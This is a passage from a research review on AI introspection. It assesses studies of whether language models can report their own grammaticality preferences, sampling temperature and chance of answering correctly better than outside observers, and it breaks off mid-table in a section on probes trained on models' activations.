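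The word-prediction coefficients are harder to interpret. On the nonsense sentences, a model's answers correlate with its own probabilities at about .16, so a noisy readout would give a slope of about .16 against similarity, but the fitted slope is .49. One possible reason is that the regression does not control for the answering model's ability, although larger models' answers were better predictors of all models' probabilities in all four sets. If capable models also resemble one another, the slope will partly measure capability. The significance levels are also less reliable than they look, because the 441 combinations of A and B reuse the same 21 models and the same items. A cleaner test would hold A fixed, compare how well its answers match its own probabilities with how well they match those of observers at different distances, and then combine the results over all 21 choices of A.

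### Is string probability all that a model knows about grammar?

The test assumes that the Direct score captures the knowledge a model would be reporting. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models hold information about grammar that their output probabilities do not fully reflect.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from versions damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that linguists had written, better than string probability did. They did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they were not just measuring how likely a sentence is. Their scores correlated only modestly with string probability, mostly between .2 and .5.

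Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for grammaticality. To check that this direction did not merely track probability, they built it from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. String probability distinguished minimal pairs better than the probe in small models, but the probe did better in some larger ones.

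A model that answers "Is this sentence grammatical?" might draw on this internal signal. Its answers could then agree poorly with its string probabilities and still be faithful reports of something inside it. This would fit with Song and colleagues' finding that the largest models' prompted answers about grammar are more accurate than their string probabilities. But both probing studies used models without chat training, and they show only that the signal exists, not that prompted answers rely on it. One could test this by comparing A's answers with probe readings from A and from other models, using the same similarity control.

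The objection is weaker for word prediction and for the three prompts that ask which sentence the model would produce, because in those cases string probability is close to the right answer by definition. Separate results for those three prompts would therefore test self-access better than the average over all eight.

### How far the result reaches

Song and colleagues present their finding as a null result and say that another setting, such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive one. They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained models to predict their own behavior and did not control for similarity between models.

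In their later paper on the definition of introspection, Song and colleagues again allow that larger or better models may be able to introspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later describe the grammar result more narrowly, as concerning "some (smaller) models". However, the 21 models in the grammar study included Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Lederman and Mahowald found that the instruction-trained version of that model could sometimes detect when they had artificially altered its activations, so size alone cannot explain why the two findings differ. Noticing a disturbance in one's own processing may be a separate ability from reporting an ordinary preference between two sentences.

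### Asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?"

A large model's answer to this question is fairly good evidence about English, and for models of 70 billion parameters or more it is better evidence than the model's string probabilities. The answer is weak evidence about which sentence that model would write, and another model's answer would be about as good.

The distinction between a model's reports and its string probabilities matters to the dispute over whether language models have learned grammar. Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model whose preference shows only in minimal pairs differs from a human speaker. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system being tested. They imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable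 to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

Song and colleagues' results support treating a model's reports about grammar and its string probabilities as separate evidence, whether the reports are right or wrong. A model that wrongly approves "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" may still write "are" almost every time. If a model correctly rejects the sentence, it may have learned from textbooks that plural subjects take plural verbs, and its answer does not show how often it follows the rule in its own writing.

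## Sampling temperature: a correct report that an observer could also make

Whoever runs a model chooses its sampling temperature, and the software applies it after the network has finished computing. Unlike the model's preference between two sentences, the temperature is not a product of the model's own computation, so a model that reports it correctly must have inferred it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argued that a model can do this, and that it is a minimal form of introspection. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald replied that anyone reading the model's output could make the same inference.

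### How temperature reaches the model

For every possible next token the network produces a score. The software that picks the token turns these scores into probabilities with a formula that appears in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025):

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / sum over all tokens m of exp(score of m / T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the token with the highest score takes all the probability, and as T grows without limit all tokens become equally likely. Suppose a model has written "Elephants are the" and only three words are in the running:

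| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| heaviest | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| loneliest | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

The scores are the same in all three columns. Temperature changes only which word the software is likely to draw, and the drawn word then becomes part of the network's input at the next step. Most language models pick their words this way, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Before the first draw, nothing inside the network depends on temperature, and afterwards temperature affects the network only through the drawn words.

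This makes temperature a hard test of privileged self-access, because an observer can see the same evidence. The model that wrote the text could still interpret that evidence better. In the example, "loneliest" is about nine times as likely at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5. The model that wrote the word computed the scores behind that ratio, whereas another model would compute somewhat different scores. If the first model's activations recorded how improbable each sampled word was, it could estimate its temperature better than an observer could.

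The advantage disappears when one word is almost certain at each step. If the most likely word has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, it still has 99% at T = 1.5, so drawing it reveals almost nothing about the temperature. Ten such draws in a row favour the lower temperature by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

### The elephant sentence

Comșa and Shanahan wanted a notion of introspection that could apply to existing models without implying consciousness. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They deliberately did not require privileged access, in line with sceptics such as Nisbett and Wilson, although they take no position on how human introspection works.

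Their first case fails the definition. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it. The account listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. The model was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work, so nothing connects the account to the process that produced the poem.

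Temperature avoids this problem, because no human has a sampling temperature to describe. A model can't have memorised the answer either, since the setting belongs to the current conversation. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and sometimes answered about body temperature. When they reminded it that it was a language model with such a setting, it answered correctly at low temperature but gave a muddled answer at high temperature.

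The prompt that worked asked for a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on what the sentence suggested about the temperature, then the single word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", noted that this was simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. The report meets the lightweight definition because the temperature affected the sentence, and the model's reasoning about that sentence led to its answer.

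Comșa and Shanahan said that the judgments were not always accurate and left measuring their accuracy to later work. They also raised a concern similar to the one their critics would press. Any model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier turns, so a report based on the conversation's history may not be a model's report about itself. They addressed this by having the model write the sentence and judge it in a single response. This helps ensure that the model reporting is the one that wrote the sentence, but a second model could still read the sentence and give the same answer.

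### Reports that follow the style of the text

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports two experiments that Song and colleagues ran in late June 2025, the month Comșa and Shanahan's paper appeared. Google no longer offered the original Gemini models, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first experiment varied the kind of sentence and the subject in the elephant prompt. Song and colleagues asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures found mainly in the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model.

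Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, regardless of the temperature. The subject mattered less, though three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were apparently judging how creative the sentence was. Creativity is a reasonable clue to temperature when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular style, but here the prompt had asked for the crazy sentences, and the models failed to account for that.

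This result shows that the reports are fragile, but it doesn't directly refute the original example, which used the neutral prompt. Comșa and Shanahan could say that the causal chain from temperature to report is intact under that prompt, and that other influences outweigh it when the experimenter dictates the style.

### Comparing the writer with other readers

The second experiment looked for a self-advantage. Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging whether the setting was high or low:

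- self-reflection, in which the model judges its own sentence in the response that contains it;
- within-model prediction, in which the same model sees the sentence in a new conversation, with a note of what kind of sentence the prompt asked for;
- across-model prediction, in which a different model gets the same information.

Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and a model reading its own sentence in a new conversation did no better than other models reading it. But accuracy was no better than chance in any of the three conditions. The reported accuracies do not support the claim, in Aoki and colleagues' account of the experiment, that a different model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the sentence.

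A tie at chance is weaker evidence against privileged access than a tie between two good predictors. If the writer and the outside readers had all been right 80% of the time, the experiment would have shown that the sentence contains usable evidence about the temperature and that the writer has no advantage in using it. When they are all guessing, the sentence may contain too little evidence for any reader, even one that could consult its own scores. This is plausible here because the sentences were short and newer models may vary their wording less. Comșa and Shanahan chose Gemini 1.0 Pro because its output changed more with temperature than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

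The design also made chance accuracy likely. Half of the selected temperatures were low and half were high, so a model that always answers HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one is right exactly half the time on those sentences. Two thirds of the items therefore provide almost no information about models that judge by style. If such a model could read its temperature from neutral sentences with 65% accuracy, its overall score would be (50 + 50 + 65) / 3 = 55%. With at most 324 sentences per model, the margin of error around 50% is about five points, so this ability could easily go unnoticed.

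Self-reflection also differed from the other two conditions in ways unrelated to self-access. The outside readers answered at temperature 0, while the writer gave its verdict at the temperature under test, which could be as high as 2 and could scramble the verdict. The writer also had extra evidence, because its paragraph of reflection was generated at the same temperature and might have been visibly odd. Comparing a model with other models that read the sentence afresh avoids both complications.

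In Comșa and Shanahan's account, the causal process from the internal state to the report runs through the sentence, which any reader can see, so they would expect an outside reader to do equally well. The missing advantage therefore doesn't undermine the claim that such a process exists, although Song and colleagues conclude that it does. The chance-level accuracy is a bigger problem for Comșa and Shanahan's account, because their definition requires an accurate report. In these four models, with these prompts, the reports mostly fail even the lightweight test.

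A stronger version of the experiment would first show that the task is possible. Experimenters could use longer texts and neutral prompts, and fix the temperature of the final verdict at 0 for every judge. With an open model, they could also calculate from its scores how well an ideal reader would do. If the ideal reader scored 90%, while outside models and the model that wrote the text both scored 70%, the null result would be much more informative.

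The argument about definitions does not depend on these numbers. Anyone who reads the generated text, with its relentless hordes and quivering scents, can guess that the temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan's own example is a correct report that an observer could also have made, and the disagreement is over whether to call that report introspection.

Song and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The ICML abstract is identical to the earlier one, so it mentions no new experiments. Comșa and Shanahan do not appear to have published a reply.

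### The cost-relative definition

Under Song and colleagues' "thicker" definition, a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about an AI system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Running the same calculation on worse hardware does not count as more computation. A model that guesses its temperature from its own sentence fails this definition, because a third party can prompt the model and judge the sentence with no more computation. Hiding the sentence in private reasoning, as Comșa and Shanahan suggest a model might do, would not change that. A model would pass if it could infer its temperature from its internal configuration when an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe to do so.

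The sleeper who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever passes the lightweight test but fails the cost-relative one, because a bystander could read the thermometer too. The comparison with the elephant sentence is imperfect, since the experimenter took the sleeper's temperature while the model produced its own evidence. A man who concludes from his own slurred speech that he is drunk would be a closer match, but anyone listening could conclude the same.

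Even this simple case depends on what counts as special knowledge. If having seen the thermometer counts, the bystander is excluded from the comparison. Any other third party would have to take the man's temperature, which is more work than reading a number, so he would count as introspecting. To avoid this result, the third party must be allowed to see whatever the subject sees.

Someone with a copy of a language model can run it on the same text and read a property off its activations with one small extra calculation, often using less computation than the model needs to write an answer. If that person is also allowed to know where in the activations to look, a model could hardly ever count as introspecting on anything a simple probe can read. Song and colleagues' definition is plausible only if knowing where to look counts as special knowledge, which they do not spell out. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective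 Interpretability* avoids this problem by specifying what the model is compared with. Under its definition, a model has privileged access if its account of itself is more causally consistent with its behaviour than the account given by another model with equal resources for training and answering and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

Song and colleagues point out a case in which their definition is too generous. Suppose a model had a shortcut for finding the value of one of its neurons with very little computation. No outsider could find it with as little, so the definition would count this as introspection, although intuitively it isn't. They suggest that a single neuron is too "low level" to be a proper object of introspection, and that one could amend the definition to exclude such states.

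The amendment would need a rule for which states are high-level enough, and comparing how much computation different methods take does not supply one. Temperature is a single number in the sampling software, no more like a thought or belief than a neuron's value is, yet Song and colleagues would count a model that inferred it from the inside as introspecting. They say they want to capture the features that matter in practice and don't expect to match every intuition about extreme cases. Even a reliable report of one neuron that takes little computation could be useful to someone who wants to learn about a model by asking it, whether or not we call it introspection.

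The two definitions also classify a more practical kind of self-report differently. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could judge how uncertain it is by privately generating several answers to a question and checking how similar they are. If the answers agree, the model reports that it is confident. This report could be accurate and would depend on the model's own workings, so it would be introspective in the lightweight sense. But a user could request the same answers and compare them with the same amount of computation, so the report would not be introspection by Song and colleagues' definition.

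## Confidence: whether a model knows its own chance of being right

A model that reports 80% confidence in an answer is claiming that it gets answers like this one right about four times in five. Unlike the sampling temperature, a model's chance of being right depends on what its network has learned, so the model might have evidence about it that an observer lacks. But it also depends on how hard the question is. Almost anyone would guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the year Idaho founded its rodeo hall of fame. A model could therefore report sensible confidence levels just by judging how hard each question looks, which another model could also do.

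*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate confidence by how well it predicts whether a model's own answers are correct. A model could do well on that test through privileged self-access or by judging how hard the question is, which an outside observer could also do. Only a comparison with such an observer can separate the two explanations. The score must also measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

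### An early cross-prediction test

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. For each question they drew 30 answers from a model, marked each one right or wrong, and trained the model on the marks. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall. The model responded sensibly to the information it had, but any reader would become more optimistic on seeing the article.

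"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, measured more than the difficulty of the question. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, A and B. A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, average P(IK) was .463 for A and .409 for B. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, it was .477 for B and .408 for A. Each model was five to seven percentage points more confident on the questions that only it answered correctly.

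Each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so the difference may come from the records. A second experiment trained both models on the same record, a control that Binder and colleagues later used. On A's record, both classifiers reached an AUC of .863. On B's record, the classifier that started from B reached .872 and the one that started from A reached .846. Kadavath and colleagues called these results "mixed but encouraging". B's lead can't be explained by B being the better predictor in general, because the two tied on A's record. Still, the evidence for a self-advantage is a lead of .026 on one of two records, from a single pair of models.

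### Twenty models on six benchmarks

Moran and Whiting asked on a much larger scale whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or a sense of difficulty that all models share. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects), LegalBench (contracts), MATH (competition problems), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SciCode (scientific programming). They removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and the Wikipedia passages that normally accompany SQuAD questions. Each benchmark supplied 421 to 1,000 questions.

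Moran and Whiting showed a model each question and asked whether it could answer correctly without further help. The model, run at temperature 0, wrote a brief explanation and then a yes or no. They compared these judgments with the model's results when it attempted the questions.

On the factual benchmarks, the models' judgments mostly followed a single scale of difficulty. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of the questions and another to 40%. If both rank the questions from easy to hard in the same order, then whenever they disagree, the first answers yes and the second no. Moran and Whiting found roughly this pattern, with models differing mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how well models attribute texts to authors of different ages, reports something similar for newer models. Their average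 stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and stated confidence was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only .12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three other models.

The shared scale also predicted success poorly on questions where the models' results and judgments varied. On SQuAD, the correlation between the models' shared confidence and their shared performance was .59 over all questions. It fell to .23 when Moran and Whiting dropped the questions on which nearly all models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same judgment. On Omni-MATH, the same exclusions lowered it from .43 to .08.

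#### Comparing models in pairs

Moran and Whiting then looked for a self-advantage directly. For every pair of models, they asked whether the one that claimed it could solve a question did better on it than the one that said it could not. Let p be 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 when it says it can answer and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two differences then splits into two parts:

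cov(p_A − p_B, c_A − c_B) = [cov(p_A, c_A) − cov(p_A, c_B)] + [cov(p_B, c_B) − cov(p_B, c_A)]

The first bracket measures how much better A's confidence tracks A's success than B's confidence does. The other bracket does the same for B, so the total is the two models' combined self-advantage. Moran and Whiting used a related rank-based measure, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged .037 on SQuAD, .025 on Omni-MATH and .072 on MATH. All three values are slightly above chance, but all except the MATH value are well below what one would expect if each model's confidence tracked only its own success.

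Even the small remainder may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Suppose A gets every question wrong and always answers no when asked to predict success. Every term that involves A is then zero because nothing about A varies, and B's ordinary ability to judge difficulty counts as a self-advantage. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the self-advantage disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. However, models of similar accuracy may also succeed on the same questions, which can hide a real advantage.

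The exception on MATH came from pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning, where the median tau was .129. While deciding whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it, then reported how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, because the model uses the ability instead of assessing it. It would also fail to meet Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, which takes into account how much computation a process uses.

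#### A model's own judgment against the consensus

A single yes or no doesn't show how confident a model is, so Moran and Whiting also asked one representative model (two for SQuAD) each question 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this score with three other predictors of whether the model would answer correctly: the average of all the models' single judgments, a simple classifier that used only features of the question's text, such as its length, and the same classifier with added features of the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no, such as how often it hedged. The table gives the AUC of each.

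| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgment | Consensus of models | Question text | Question text and model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | .474 | .532 | .662 | .788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | .630 | .742 | .634 | .703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | .632 | .630 | .635 | .706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | .590 | .657 | .543 | .539 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | .664 | .728 | .564 | .619 |
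| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | .622 | .750 | .536 | .657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | .731 | .751 | .502 | .683 |

The consensus predicted a model's success better than the model did in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they tied. This result is weaker than it looks because averaging many judgments cancels the errors of individual models, so a consensus can beat a model that has some private information about itself. A more direct test would add the model's own judgment to the consensus and see whether the prediction improves.

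The models' own judgments did better against the classifiers. They clearly beat the question-only classifier on SciCode, Omni-MATH and SQuAD, tied with it on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and lost to it on LegalBench, where Gemini Flash did worse than chance. So on three benchmarks the models' confidence carried more information than the surface of the question, although this classifier has no factual knowledge and a language model would be harder to beat. The classifier that also used the model's reasoning won on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro but lost on SciCode and Omni-MATH. On SQuAD it beat Claude 3 Haiku and lost to GPT-4o. Its input includes what the model wrote about its own chances, so its wins suggest that models put useful information into their reasoning but don't use it when they choose yes or no. They don't show that an outside predictor without that text would do as well.

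*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model's confidence predicts its correctness only because some questions are harder for all models. It measures a question's difficulty for one model by how many of three other models solved it. Among questions of equal difficulty, stated confidence separated a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones with an average AUC of .74 across four models and nine benchmarks. But three other models give only a rough measure of difficulty, and an outside model that read the same attempts might have separated them equally well.

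Models can also show confidence by acting on it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate. Most models chose to answer more often when they had got the question right in an earlier test, but the correlation never exceeded .32. For several models, the relationship remained after controlling for surface cues such as question length. The game has no outside observer, so it cannot show whether another model would have made the same choices.

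### Training two models to predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues repeated the second experiment of Kadavath and colleagues with larger and more dissimilar models in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025). They collected free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and marked them right or wrong. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 of its own marked answers and, separately, on about 10,000 of the other's. In one version of the test, the trained model saw only the question and was asked whether the named model would answer it correctly. In the other, it also saw the named model's answer and was asked whether that answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "yes".

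| Model whose correctness is predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | .831 | .763 | .846 | .838 |
| Qwen | Llama | .828 | .732 | .844 | .784 |
| Llama | Llama | .776 | .747 | .807 | .788 |
| Llama | Qwen | .782 | .753 | .844 | .875 |

When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen and Llama were about equally accurate for each target, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither has special knowledge of its own correctness. However, the accuracy figures are weak evidence because Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about as well as any of these predictors.

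The AUCs are more informative and fit the conclusion slightly less well. Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, but it led by .031 when predicting itself and by only .006 when predicting Llama. This difference of .025 is about the size of the one Kadavath and colleagues found. With roughly 3,500 test questions, the sampling error of each AUC is about .01, so chance could account for much of the difference. If models have a self-advantage of this kind, it is small.

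With the answer visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness far better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, which lets it check the answer. Llama judges its answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so a false belief behind a wrong answer will also make that answer look right. In a similar test with Google's Gemma 3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter version predicted the smaller model's correctness with 83.1% accuracy. The pattern does not depend on fine-tuning. Among five models that had not been fine-tuned, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models' correctness, and Mistral-7B was the worst predictor of its own.

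Models may also favour an answer because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as theirs rather than the user's, largely regardless of whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B endorsed 68% of its own wrong answers when asked to check them. It was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers, though those may have been easier to recognise as wrong.

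Xiao and colleagues reasoned from their null result that if a model has no special knowledge of its own correctness, records of other models' successes and failures should also be useful for training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted their correctness with an average accuracy of 82.9%. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's record, averaged 80.7% with the same total amount of training. Even for predicting Qwen3-8B's own correctness, training on all eight records worked better than training on its own record. Most of what the predictors learned must therefore have been common to many models. Some of it was specific to the target model, since removing the target's name from the training prompts lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% in one version of the test, but that information came from the records and not from inner access.

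### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence that stated confidence depends on something inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), they tested whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it, or forms it on finishing an answer and retrieves it later. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence in words such as "Almost certain". They focused on the activations at the line break straight after the answer. Because a language model processes text from left to right, the later request for a rating can't affect those activations.

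Researchers raised or lowered the model's rating by adding a pattern that represents high or low confidence to the activations at the line break. Copying in the activations from a different question that the model had rated high or low also shifted the rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. In another experiment, preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer while it produced the rating had no more effect than a control, but preventing it from looking back at the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. The rating therefore draws on a state that the model had already formed.

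The activations at the line break record more than how probable the answer was. They explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues leave open whether this process is introspection in a strong sense. Lindsey gives a reason for caution, since earlier work found that the mechanism a model uses to decide whether it knows about a person or thing appears to be separate from the one that retrieves the facts. A model could thus answer questions about its knowledge using a dedicated circuit, without examining the activations that hold the knowledge.

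### Confidence as readiness to commit

Even if the ratings reflect an internal state, that state may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model was then shown its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUC .16 higher. The probability that a model assigned to its answer showed no such gap. In the models without step-by-step reasoning, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of .62 to .80 against .53 to .65.

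The fact that confidence predicts abstention better than correctness proves little by itself, because this would happen in any model that abstains when its confidence falls below some level, even if that confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. Across the models without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC .64) but not correctness (.49). A probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer also predicted later abstention much better than correctness. Adding a pattern specific to stated confidence to that model's activations changed how often it abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had already linked internal confidence signals to abstention.

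None of this establishes a self-advantage, because Kumaran compared stated confidence with the model's answer probabilities, not with another model's predictions. His two questions are also similar, so a model that rates an answer highly and later agrees to stand by it may be judging the same answer in the same way twice.

### Can a report follow an internal state and still lose to an outsider?

It can, because two links connect a report of confidence to correctness. The report has to follow the internal state, and the state has to carry information about correctness. If the report depends on correctness only through the state, and the relationships are linear, then

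correlation of report with correctness = correlation of report with state × correlation of state with correctness

Suppose that a model's reports of its state have a correlation of .9 with that state, but the state has a correlation of only .3 with correctness. The reports' correlation with correctness is then .27. An outside model that judges only how hard the question looks might reach .35, yet it might be far worse at predicting the state itself or the decisions that depend on it.

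The results of Moran and Whiting and of Xiao and colleagues are therefore compatible with models that report an internal state accurately. They count more directly against the idea that this state carries more information about a model's correctness than a good outside observer could work out. Kumaran's experiment would test self-access if it added a second model that sees the same question and answer and predicts whether the first will commit to that answer. If the first model's stated confidence predicted its decisions better than the second model did, the first would have a self-advantage about its own conduct, even if it had none about its correctness.

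Someone who wants to know whether a model will stand by its answer has reason to ask that model, but a stronger model may be a better judge of whether the answer is right. Some systems send each question to whichever model reports the most confidence. On Moran and Whiting's evidence, this adds almost nothing when the models are about equally accurate.

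## Correctness signals inside the model: when agreement hides an advantage

If a model's stated confidence predicts its success no better than another model's would, the model may have no private information to report, or it may have some and fail to express it. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on activations instead of relying on stated confidence. They found a small self-advantage for factual questions, which disappears when all the questions are scored together.

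### Probes on a model's own and on other models' activations

The researchers have one model, the target, answer a set of questions, and they mark each answer right or wrong. They also run the questions through other models and record every model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. They train one probe to predict from the target's own activations whether the target's answer is correct, and other probes to predict the same thing from another model's activations. The self-advantage is the AUC of the target's own probe minus the AUC of the best probe trained on another model's activations.

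All the probes learn from the target's record, so the outside probes lack only the target's internal response to the question. Ashuach and colleagues treat activations as a mixture of public information that any model can extract from the text, such as a question's topic, and private information, such as whether this particular model retrieved the answer from memory.

The main targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each also served as an outside observer for the other two. Another observer was an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers and does not answer questions. The researchers also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether the results depend on size. Three datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers left out HotpotQA's usual supporting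 documents so that the models had to rely on memory. They put a probe on every fifth layer and averaged the AUCs.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no general advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. On the factual questions, only Gemma's own probe beat the probes built on other models' activations, by about .02. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its lead seems to come from a better representation of the questions rather than from privileged self-access. In mathematics, no model's own probe led. Xiao and colleagues had reached the same null result with fine-tuned models.

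### How agreement hides an advantage

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This much agreement can make a real self-advantage look like a deficit.

Suppose models A and B attempt 1,000 questions and agree on 800, meaning that both succeed or both fail. An observer that has only B's results and predicts the same results for A will be right on 80% of the questions.

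Now suppose a predictor with access to A's activations is right on 78% of the agreed questions and 60% of the 200 disputed ones. It gets 624 + 120 = 744 questions right, or 74.4%. This is 5.6 points below the observer, although only the predictor has private information about A.

A real outside probe must estimate B's results from B's activations, so it is weaker than the observer in the example. But it benefits in the same way. Because the two models usually succeed together, whatever B's activations contain about B's own chance of success also helps to predict whether A succeeds. A tie on the full test set could therefore mean that neither model has private information, or that both do and the outside probe uses B's in place of A's.

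The problem probably gets worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. High accuracy also limits how much two models can disagree. If each answers 95% of questions correctly, they can differ on at most 10% of them, so a test on the full set will mostly measure what they share.

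### Scoring only the disputed questions

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes again on disagreement subsets, the questions that only the target or only the observer got right. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, a probe on the observer's activations could have learned to predict the observer's result and reverse it, because the target succeeds on these questions exactly when the observer fails.

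On the disputed factual questions, the target's own probe beat the outside probes for all three smaller models on all three datasets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows results from the version that adds Qwen3-32B as both a target and an observer, which makes the outside probes harder to beat. Each number is the AUC of the target's own probe minus the AUC of the best probe from another model, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

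| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disputed | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
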